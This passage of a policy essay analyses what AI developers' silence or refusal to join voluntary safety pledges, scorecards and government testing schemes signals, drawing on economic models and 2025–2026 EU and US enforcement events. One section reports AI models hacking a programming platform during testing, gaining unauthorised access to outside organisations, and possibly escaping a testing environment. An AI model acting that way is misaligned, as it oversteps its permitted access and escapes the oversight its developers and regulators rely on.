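I expect countersignalling to be rarer in AI than in restaurants or economics departments, because it works only if the audience can get good evidence elsewhere. Diners can read hundreds of customer reviews, but outsiders have few independent ways to judge whether a model is safe. Even Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety, signed both of the autumn 2026 pledges. A developer that claims it doesn't need to sign should be able to point to outside evidence that its models are safe.

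### When audiences suspect too little

A silent developer can also escape suspicion it deserves. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information, and another, the receiver, had to act with or without it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when they got nothing. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

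Buyers of AI systems rarely find out whether what they inferred from a developer's silence was correct. Serious failures are uncommon, and a developer that withheld a result is unlikely to publish it later.

Film studios seem to profit from the same weakness. They usually show a film to critics before it opens, and when they don't, filmgoers should suspect that it is bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found in *To Review or Not to Review?* that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more US box-office revenue, and that audiences tended to be disappointed. Their follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), covers 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009, of which studios withheld 163. Critics eventually rated these about 32 percentile points lower than the rest, but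 they earned more than films with similar ratings, advertising and numbers of cinemas.

The economists warn that withholding a film from critics may not have caused the extra revenue, because studios chose which films to withhold, and horror and suspense films were overrepresented among them. But an earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found no extra revenue abroad or in DVD sales, where buyers have usually had time to see the reviews. That makes it more likely that the missing reviews caused the increase.

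The earlier version also estimated that filmgoers reason through only one or two steps. In the example of ten developers, someone who stopped after one round would value a silent developer at 3, and someone who stopped after two would value it at 2. At the end of the process, the only developer still silent is worth 1. Studios appear to have noticed, and they withheld about 6% of films in 2000–2005 and 18% in 2006–2009. If AI developers find that customers don't react to a missing model card, they may leave it out more often too.

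Salad dressing is a less clear case. Before a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory for most foods, producers chose whether to use them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) reports that every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, which is roughly what the theory of unraveling predicts. But the unraveling was incomplete, since the unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

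This doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. They may have correctly guessed the average fat content of the unlabelled dressings but been unable to tell the fattiest from the moderately fatty, in which case any label would have hurt sales of the fattiest. Similarly, an observer may be able to infer from an AI developer's silence that it is probably not among the best, but not whether it is mediocre or dangerous.

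Specialists are more likely to suspect too much. A journalist or official with a list of signatories will notice every company that didn't sign, and may forget how many careful ones had a reason not to.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

Smith notes that the model of uncertain evidence also covers managers who don't care about the share price or can't credibly convey the information they have. The 1 − p in the formula can therefore stand for every kind of silence unrelated to quality.

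But a developer with a bad result can give a plausible reason for staying silent. Although outsiders can't observe a company's motive, they can often see whether it accepts an arrangement that would remove the obstacle it complains of.

A company's lawyers may advise against making public safety promises because a regulator or shareholder could sue if the company broke them. Meta, for example, cited legal uncertainties when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But as with Grossman's warranties, the risk is lower for a company that expects to keep its promise, so safe developers have less reason to stay silent than unsafe ones. A developer that tests every model risks little by promising to do so. Legal risk is a more convincing reason for silence when the promise is vague, because even a careful company can't be sure a court would agree that it had "prioritized" something.

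An outsider can check whether the developer does the same work without promising it. A report on completed tests describes the past and can't commit the developer to anything, so a developer worried only about promises should be willing to publish one. (A bad result could help someone suing over harm, but a developer that withholds it for that reason is hiding bad news.) An outsider can also check what else the developer promises. If its advertising makes sweeping claims about reliability, its lawyers evidently don't object to promises in general.

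**Security and trade secrets.** Some details of a developer's safeguards would help attackers or rivals. Smith's account of competition suggests that disclosing good news hurts a firm if rivals can use the news themselves, but much less if it only shows that the firm is ahead. A rival could copy a training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, but not the resulting refusal rate, so a claim of trade secrecy is believable for the method and weak for the refusal rate.

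A developer that withholds sensitive material for security reasons can still show it to a government institute or an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and let that body publish its conclusion. Its security argument looks like a pretext if it refuses even this when the evaluator has a good record of keeping secrets, or if it publishes the same kind of detail whenever it is flattering. If several rivals have already released similar material without any known harm, the developer should be able to explain why its case is different.

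The rule T = 2c shows why the same silence can mean different things for different companies. As an invented example, suppose that getting an outside evaluation and publishing it costs $500,000. For a large developer, the difference between the worst and the best safety reputation might be worth $100 million in sales. The cost is then 0.005 of what is at stake, and only the bottom 1% would stay silent. For a start-up with $2 million at stake, the cost is 0.25 of that amount, and the bottom half would stay silent. An observer should therefore treat the large company's silence as a much worse sign.

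Outsiders can judge whether a company lacks the resources for a safety practice by comparing the practice's cost with the company's funding and staff. They can also see whether it does inexpensive things, such as publishing results it already has, and whether it accepts free testing when offered. Lack of resources should stop being an excuse once the company raises a few hundred million dollars, and it is a poor reason to decline a pledge that requires nothing expensive.

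A company may opt out because it objects to the text, but this is the easiest excuse to invent, because any text written by a committee contains something to dislike. A company with a sincere objection usually names the clause and says what it would accept instead. If it wanted a better text, it would have sent its comments while the drafters could still use them. It can also carry out the parts it accepts, and say that it is doing so.

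The best evidence of whether an objection is sincere comes from how the company responds after drafters remove the clause it complained about. If it signs, the objection was probably sincere, but if it objects to another clause, observers have reason to doubt both objections. Such texts are sometimes revised within weeks, as with the White House commitments, which had a narrower scope in July 2023 than in September.

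**Conflicting national demands.** A developer that operates in several countries may be unable to satisfy all of their governments. One government may want foreign evaluators to have access to a model while another restricts what the company can share abroad. If the conflict is legal, the company can cite the statute or order, and every developer under the same law should face the same conflict. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies that signed the Paris Call, so an American developer that did not sign could not plausibly claim that US law forbade it.

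Informal pressure is harder to check, since officials may apply it privately and to some companies more than others. But outsiders can see which companies depend heavily on government contracts or export licences, and so have the most to lose by displeasing a government. They can also see whether a company follows the practice in substance without signing. A developer that fears only the political consequences of signing can still let independent evaluators test its models and publish what they find.

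## How taking part becomes expected

Hold-outs can come under more suspicion as others join, but this depends on who has joined and who is left. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that when people do good deeds partly for their reputation, one person's good deed can make others more or less likely to copy it, depending on whether the fear of stigma or the wish for honour is stronger.

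### Honour and stigma

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, give these two words exact meanings. Suppose that better developers are more willing to join, so that everyone above some cut-off in quality takes part and everyone below it stays out. Honour is the average quality of those in, and stigma is the average quality of those out. The difference is what joining does for a developer's reputation:

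reputational return = average quality of those in − average quality of those out

When the cut-off falls and another developer joins, the average for developers taking part and the average for those staying out both fall, because the newcomer is worse than everyone already in and better than everyone still out. The return to joining grows only if the average for those staying out falls faster.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 with density 2v, which means that good developers are common and very bad ones are rare. If everyone above a cut-off c joins, a share 1 − c² takes part. Those in average (2/3)(1 − c³)/(1 − c²), those out average 2c/3, and the difference simplifies to

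return = 2 / [3(1 + c)]

With a cut-off of 0.9, 19% of developers take part. They average 0.95 and the rest average 0.60, so the return is about 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.1, 99% take part and average 0.67, while the other 1% average only 0.07. The return rises to 0.61. Those who take part now get less honour, but staying out is far more damaging because no decent developers are left among those who stay out.

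This result depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers who take part have an average quality of (1 + c)/2 and those who don't have an average of c/2, so the return is 0.5 however many take part. If bad developers are common and good ones rare, with density 2(1 − v), the return shrinks as more take part, from 0.61 at 1% to 0.33 at 99%.

Bénabou and Tirole think the most realistic distribution has a single peak, with most people in the middle. The return is then usually high when almost nobody or almost everybody takes part, and lowest in between. Giving a kidney to a stranger brings honour because few people do it. Treating one's family decently brings no honour because almost everyone does it, but failing to do so brings great stigma. By the same logic, a safety pledge that about half of developers have signed puts little pressure on the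 other half.

### How participation can jump

A growing return can also make participation jump. Suppose that joining costs every developer 0.576, measured on the same scale as reputation, and that a developer of quality v gets a benefit of 0.25v from the practice itself, since careful developers have more use for it. With density 2v again, joining is worth the following to a developer exactly at the cut-off:

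| Share taking part | Reputational return | Benefit from the practice itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.351 | 0.225 | 0.576 |
| 51% | 0.392 | 0.175 | 0.567 |
| 75% | 0.444 | 0.125 | 0.569 |
| 91% | 0.513 | 0.075 | 0.588 |
| 99% | 0.606 | 0.025 | 0.631 |

With 19% of developers taking part, the one at the cut-off gains exactly as much by joining as it gives up, so participation stays there. If a summit host persuaded half the industry to join, the increase would not last, because joining would be worth only 0.567 to the least committed members, too little to keep them in. At 91%, joining is worth 0.588, which is enough for the next developer to join. Once participation passes about 84%, each developer that joins makes staying out worse for the next, until all have joined.

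A small fall in cost can have the same effect. The total in the table is at least about 0.5665 at every level of participation, so if a shorter form cut the cost from 0.576 to 0.566, a saving of less than 2%, participation would rise from 19% to 100%. It would stay there even if the cost later returned to 0.576, because the first developer to leave would look like the worst one and lose 0.67 in reputation.

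The jump happens only if developers care enough about reputation relative to the practice's own benefits. If the benefit were 0.7v instead of 0.25v, participation would rise smoothly as the cost fell. Bénabou and Tirole make a similar assumption in *Laws and Norms* to rule out jumps, though even then each person who joins can make others more willing to join.

The best evidence they cite is a study of local councils in Britain by Besley, Jensen and Persson. About 97% of people paid their local tax until the government replaced it with a very unpopular poll tax, which lasted from 1990 to 1993. Evasion rose to about 15%. It fell only slowly after the old kind of tax came back, and was still above its original level in 2009. This fits the idea that people are readier to break a rule once others have broken it. But the study covers millions of taxpayers, and the same may not hold for the small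 number of leading AI developers.

### What makes a refusal visible

Reputation puts pressure on hold-outs only if people know who they are. The model multiplies the reputational return from taking part by a single number, which represents how closely others watch and how much their opinion matters. If hardly anyone is watching, even a large gap in reputation between participants and hold-outs creates little pressure to take part.

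A published list of signatories helps, but it names only the companies that joined, so readers have to work out which ones are missing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, starts with a list of companies instead. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it chose nine developers, mainly by how capable their models were, and recorded which voluntary practices each had adopted. Seven had signed the Seoul commitments. Four had signed the EU's code of practice in full, and a fifth had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Three had reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which publishes developers' answers to a long questionnaire about safety and governance.

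If the honour and stigma model is right, a developer that didn't sign in Seoul faces more stigma than one that didn't report to the G7. The Institute also notes that the three Chinese developers are not based in a G7 country, so their absence may mean that the scheme was aimed at others rather than that they refused to take part.

The Institute chooses which companies the index covers, and a developer cannot get out of it by declining to cooperate. The nine companies it chose do not include Microsoft or Amazon, the two that attended the White House lunch without signing, so the index contains nothing about what they declined.

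The Institute also emailed a 35-question survey to the nine developers on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. After a deadline like this, a company can't explain its failure to respond by saying that its lawyers are still reviewing the questions.

### How AI scorecards treat missing information

The Future of Life Institute openly wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven outside experts grade the developers in six areas, and the overall score is the average of the six grades, where 4.0 is an A and a score near zero is an F. The 2025 scores in this table come from the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

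| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | yes | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | no | no |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | no | no |
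| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | no | no |

The five developers that answered the survey took the top five places, with an average grade of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering can itself affect a developer's grade, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators and the answers give the experts evidence they would otherwise lack.

xAI shows how hard it is to separate these effects. It had answered in every edition since the first, and when it stopped, its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Z.ai did answer, and its grade in the same area fell from C- to D. Silence can therefore explain only part of xAI's decline at most.

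Half of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in something voluntary. One records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader from the nine companies to sign it. A developer that disagrees with a ban isn't hiding anything by not signing, so the experts have good reason to give this indicator less weight than a missing test result. They can do so because the Institute sets no fixed weights.

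The experts also don't treat every missing document alike. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't published safety frameworks, but in that category the experts gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The Institute says the ratings of the Chinese companies without a framework largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published a framework, got only a D.

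Publishing a framework has become much more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Tracking these frameworks depends on a few small groups. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates the frameworks, supplied the criteria that the Institute uses, and its ratings were up to date in July 2026. Two other trackers, both run by Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025.

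The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish about their models, from training data to safety tests. For the 2024 edition, the researchers required companies to submit a report, and 14 did. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Only seven of the 13 submitted a report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for the other six themselves, mostly from public documents.

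Participation therefore halved, but staying out also became riskier. A company that sent nothing could be missing from the results in 2024, whereas in 2025 it could finish last, as xAI and Midjourney did with 14 points each. Ten of the companies contacted still don't appear in the results.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the index. They rewrote the indicators and added companies that disclose little, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they also made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

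A company could earn points without submitting a report. Anthropic was one of the six that submitted nothing, but it earned almost every point that OpenAI earned, plus some that OpenAI didn't, because it had already published the information elsewhere.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, these developers would be responding to stigma more than to honour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives less weight to outside pressure of any kind and attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency. Scores ran from 14 to 95 (IBM's), which suggests that the industry has not settled on a norm of openness.

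### What happened when CDP gave out Fs

CDP, a non-profit that asks companies to report on climate change, forests and water, has scored disclosure on a far larger scale. For years it gave an F to companies that didn't respond or sent too little information to score. More than 29,500 companies got an F in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows*.

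BusinessGreen's *CDP* (2025) reports that a record 22,777 companies disclosed in 2024, and CDP counted just over 22,100 in 2025. More companies than that, 29,500, received an F. A grade shared by so many is weak evidence about any one of them, and a finance director whose company received an F could point to many respectable companies that did too.

More direct pressure seems to have worked better. Each year CDP organises banks and investors to write to companies that haven't disclosed. CDP Turkey's *CDP Non-Disclosure Campaign 2020 Results Have Been Released* reports that 206 of the 1,025 companies they approached in 2020 responded (20%). In 2022, 388 of 1,466 did (26%). CDP's *Financial institutions piling the pressure on global companies to disclose environmental impact* puts this at 2.3 times the rate in a control group, which implies that about 11% of the control companies disclosed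 without a letter. CDP estimated in 2025 that the letters made companies 2.5 times as likely to disclose.

These figures probably overstate the effect. CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* (2026) explains that the leading investors choose which companies to approach, and they may well pick those they expect to listen. Even if the letters caused the whole difference, they persuaded about one company in seven, and roughly three-quarters of those approached still didn't disclose. A shareholder's letter also implies some leverage over the company, which a bad grade from a non-profit doesn't.

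Silence should damage a company more on an AI scorecard than on CDP's, because the AI table lists nine developers instead of tens of thousands of companies. Journalists can name every developer that fails, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) did. But banks don't write to developers asking them to answer the Institute's survey, as they do to companies for CDP's.

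### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

A developer could answer every question, publish every document and still release a dangerous model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the Institute's scores don't certify how safely a particular model will behave. If developers can earn a good score mostly through good paperwork, pressure to raise their scores will lead them to produce more of it.

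The scorers concede much of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and spent more time with the researchers scored considerably higher, so their index partly measures effort. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and can't easily tell a developer with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. CDP scores only a company's own response, and its guide to the 2026 scores says they measure disclosure and maturity, not absolute environmental performance.

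They answer that their scoring gives little credit for paperwork alone. On CDP's four-level scale, a complete form earns only a D, and an A requires evidence of best practice. In 2025, 4% of the companies it scored got an A. The Transparency Index gives separate points for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a safety test, and its researchers found that most developers' evaluations fall short on this kind of detail. The Institute grades one area, current harms, largely on how models perform in outside safety tests and how well their safeguards hold up.

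The Institute's grades partly support this. xAI is one of only two developers in the index that publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves, but it still failed overall. Meta got a C- for its published safety framework but a D- for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework, got a higher grade for current harms, a C-.

But current harms make up only one-sixth of the overall score, and Meta finished well ahead of both Chinese companies. Most of the other five areas depend heavily on what a developer writes down or agrees to tell people. A developer wanting a better score quickly could publish a framework and answer the survey, which is easier than making its models harder to misuse.

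Scorers could reduce one part of the problem by reporting silence separately from poor performance. An F for not responding looks the same as an F for terrible results, so scorers who give one are inferring poor performance on the reader's behalf. CDP has stopped doing this and now lists companies that don't respond, or that send too little to score, as "Did not disclose". That label is just as visible, but it leaves readers to decide what the silence means.

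## How governments and buyers attach consequences to staying out

The Future of Life Institute and CDP can publicise a company's silence but can't compel an answer. Governments can demand the missing information, delay a product or stop buying from the company. In 2026 the European Union and the United States both used such powers on AI developers, alongside practices that their officials called voluntary.

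### A voluntary way to obey a compulsory law

The EU's AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

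The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act by some other method. Refusing the code is therefore weaker evidence of poor safety than refusing a safety test would be.

Signing the code mostly spares a company work and uncertainty, because a signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that stays out should explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) will know less about what the company is doing. Bertuzzi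 (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as less scrutiny.

The Commission asks non-signatories more questions because it lacks information, and a company can remove that reason by supplying it. This is a mild use of inference, since the regulator treats a missing signature as grounds for asking, not as proof of anything. A smaller fine for signatories is closer to leverage, because two companies could break the same rule and pay different amounts if only one had signed. The difference could be large, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025, 3% would be about $6 billion.

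Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Anyone can check part of this objection by comparing the code with the Act. A gap analysis would test it better, because Meta would have to list the measures it leaves out and what it does instead. If it left out only measures with no basis in the Act, Kaplan's reason would look sincere. But the analysis would go to the AI Office, and the public might never see it.

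xAI signed the safety and security chapter and nothing else. It said at the time that the copyright provisions overreached and that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page notes that xAI must therefore show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". xAI's choice is easier to interpret than Meta's. A company that accepts the chapter on dangerous capabilities and refuses the one on copyright has given outsiders more reason to wonder about its training data than about its safety tests.

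The same page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are not among them. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred tool, with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Those powers allow the office to demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model.

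The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, interprets them to mean that the office expects a provider to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, refusing to sign gained Meta less than it may have hoped. Kaplan complained that the code demands more than the Act, yet the office would be using the code's chapters to judge companies that had rejected them. The suggested gap analysis also makes the code the standard of comparison for everyone.

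The office decided whom to question partly by which developers had stayed silent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office had not written to every provider about safety because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal requests.

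Companies must reply to a formal request, though replying to an informal one was optional. A company that ignores the formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. This is a sensible way for a regulator to use an adverse inference. Answering a question takes an innocent company some staff time, so even weak suspicion can justify asking, and the answer replaces the suspicion with evidence. Formal requests also make concealment less attractive, because a developer that stays silent may gain only a few months.

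The Commission didn't name the companies that received the August requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation. Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies that refused the code have had to answer more questions than companies that signed it.

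OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies whose questioning is public, are both signatories. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

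A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

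Signing did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic once there was direct evidence of a problem, and it should not have. The size of the AI Office may also matter more than who has signed. Soares reports that the office has 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI urged it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it did, it would question a leading developer often, whether or not that developer had signed, and might never question a minor one that had refused.

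### From testing agreements to an executive order

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and its government began testing new models under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let a small office in the Commerce Department evaluate their models before and after release. The office was first called the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

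These agreements carried no stated penalty for staying out. Because the department announced them, outsiders could see that Meta and Amazon were not among the five, but not whether CAISI had asked either company to join. Any inference from their absence was therefore weak.

The government took a stronger interest after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House drafted an executive order on testing such models and invited technology executives to a signing in May, but canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies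 down.

President Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The main change cut the period in which the government could examine a model from 90 days to 30. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days come before the release to partners.

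A developer that declines to give access may still be unable to avoid the label. Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asks, and that the order creates no right to see the assessment and no way to appeal it.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as voluntary in form but adds that it sets up substantial machinery for reviewing models before release. The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, and they keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

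### Export controls and a delayed launch

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public use. They returned on 1 July.

The controls showed every other developer how quickly the government could take a product off the market, but they were not a penalty for opting out. Anthropic could not have declined the voluntary framework that the order called for, because it did not exist until August. The company had been letting the government test its models since 2024, and it had publicly called the order "an important step". It had also announced what Mythos could do, so no one needed to infer a hidden danger from its silence.

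On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat behind the request.

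That reading is plausible, though it rests on the order of events. OpenAI has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government and may have agreed that a gradual release was prudent. Still, a company comparing the two cases would have seen that OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days after the public had started using them. If leverage played a role, it didn't depend on anyone thinking worse of OpenAI.

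The administration said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. That month, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 1 September, it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could still share those models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

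If participation in a voluntary safety program is secret, the public can't suspect the companies that haven't joined, and customers can't reward those that have. The government still knows who has joined, and it can treat a company differently without telling anyone why. A developer that refuses may therefore face little public stigma but considerable risk in its private dealings with the government.

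CAISI's evaluations have become less visible as well. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, published a week after the signing, that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing, but outsiders lost one way to learn the results.

### A licence or a security measure?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after officials agreed. The article's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October piece on the framework's open questions, so the two shouldn't count as independent support. Conner worries more that officials could use approval to favour allies or demand changes to what models say. The administration's fight with Anthropic and its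 refusal to publish the rules make that worry harder to dismiss.

The security argument for early access is that a model could do great damage on the day of its release if it finds serious software flaws faster than people can fix them. Letting the government and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids use it first gives them time to repair their systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein made this argument in May, when the draft still had a 90-day window. They accepted that a participating lab would release its model later than a lab that stayed out, and that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favor some companies, but they thought better security justified these drawbacks.

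Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, since a government can have a good reason for stopping a release and still, in effect, be running a licensing system. They differ on how far they trust officials to act only on the danger, and outsiders can't check whether officials do so while the benchmark is classified and the framework is secret.

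Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that without an orderly process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. That describes June 2026 fairly well. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the order had been in force for ten days and officials had not yet written the framework. The delay to GPT-5.6 also came before the framework. These events show what the government was willing to do without settled rules, but they may be a poor guide to how it behaves with them.

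Even on the more favourable reading, the practice looks mandatory in effect, at least for a developer that wants to release a highly capable closed model in the United States. Other developers face less pressure. According to Allen, the framework covers certain models whose code developers keep private, which would exclude models that anyone can download. A Chinese developer that has no American contracts and publishes its weights has much less to lose by ignoring the framework.

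### When the government is the customer

A government can also pressure a developer by refusing to buy from it. The clearest case is Anthropic's contract dispute with the Defense Department, which began in February 2026, before the testing order. Conner describes a negotiation about providing AI on classified systems, and Allen refers to a company's red lines on how customers could use its technology. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a separate order told the whole government to stop using its products. A court has temporarily blocked both.

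The "supply chain risk" label came from a dispute over what the customer could do with Anthropic's models, though it sounds like a finding that the models were unsafe. Anthropic had not opted out of voluntary safety practices. It had signed the EU's code in full, had let the government test its models for about two years, and led the Future of Life Institute's index. Even perfect proof that the models were safe would not have settled the dispute, but different contract terms might have. By the test in the first section, the label is leverage without any inference about safety.

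The case also shows that a buyer can punish a developer for refusing to remove a limit on dangerous uses as easily as for refusing a safety test. Tillipman writes that every other leading developer had seen the consequences of defying the government, and gives this as part of the reason they welcomed the June order. They may also have welcomed it because the framework's terms were still open, so companies that agreed could help write them, and because supporting a voluntary scheme is a good way to argue against a compulsory one.

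Tillipman's main argument is that purchasing can turn the June framework into a requirement even if the disclaimer is sincere. She describes three routes.

Congress can set conditions by law on what agencies may buy. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how their products met the standard, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate version for the government. Congress has passed no similar law for frontier models.

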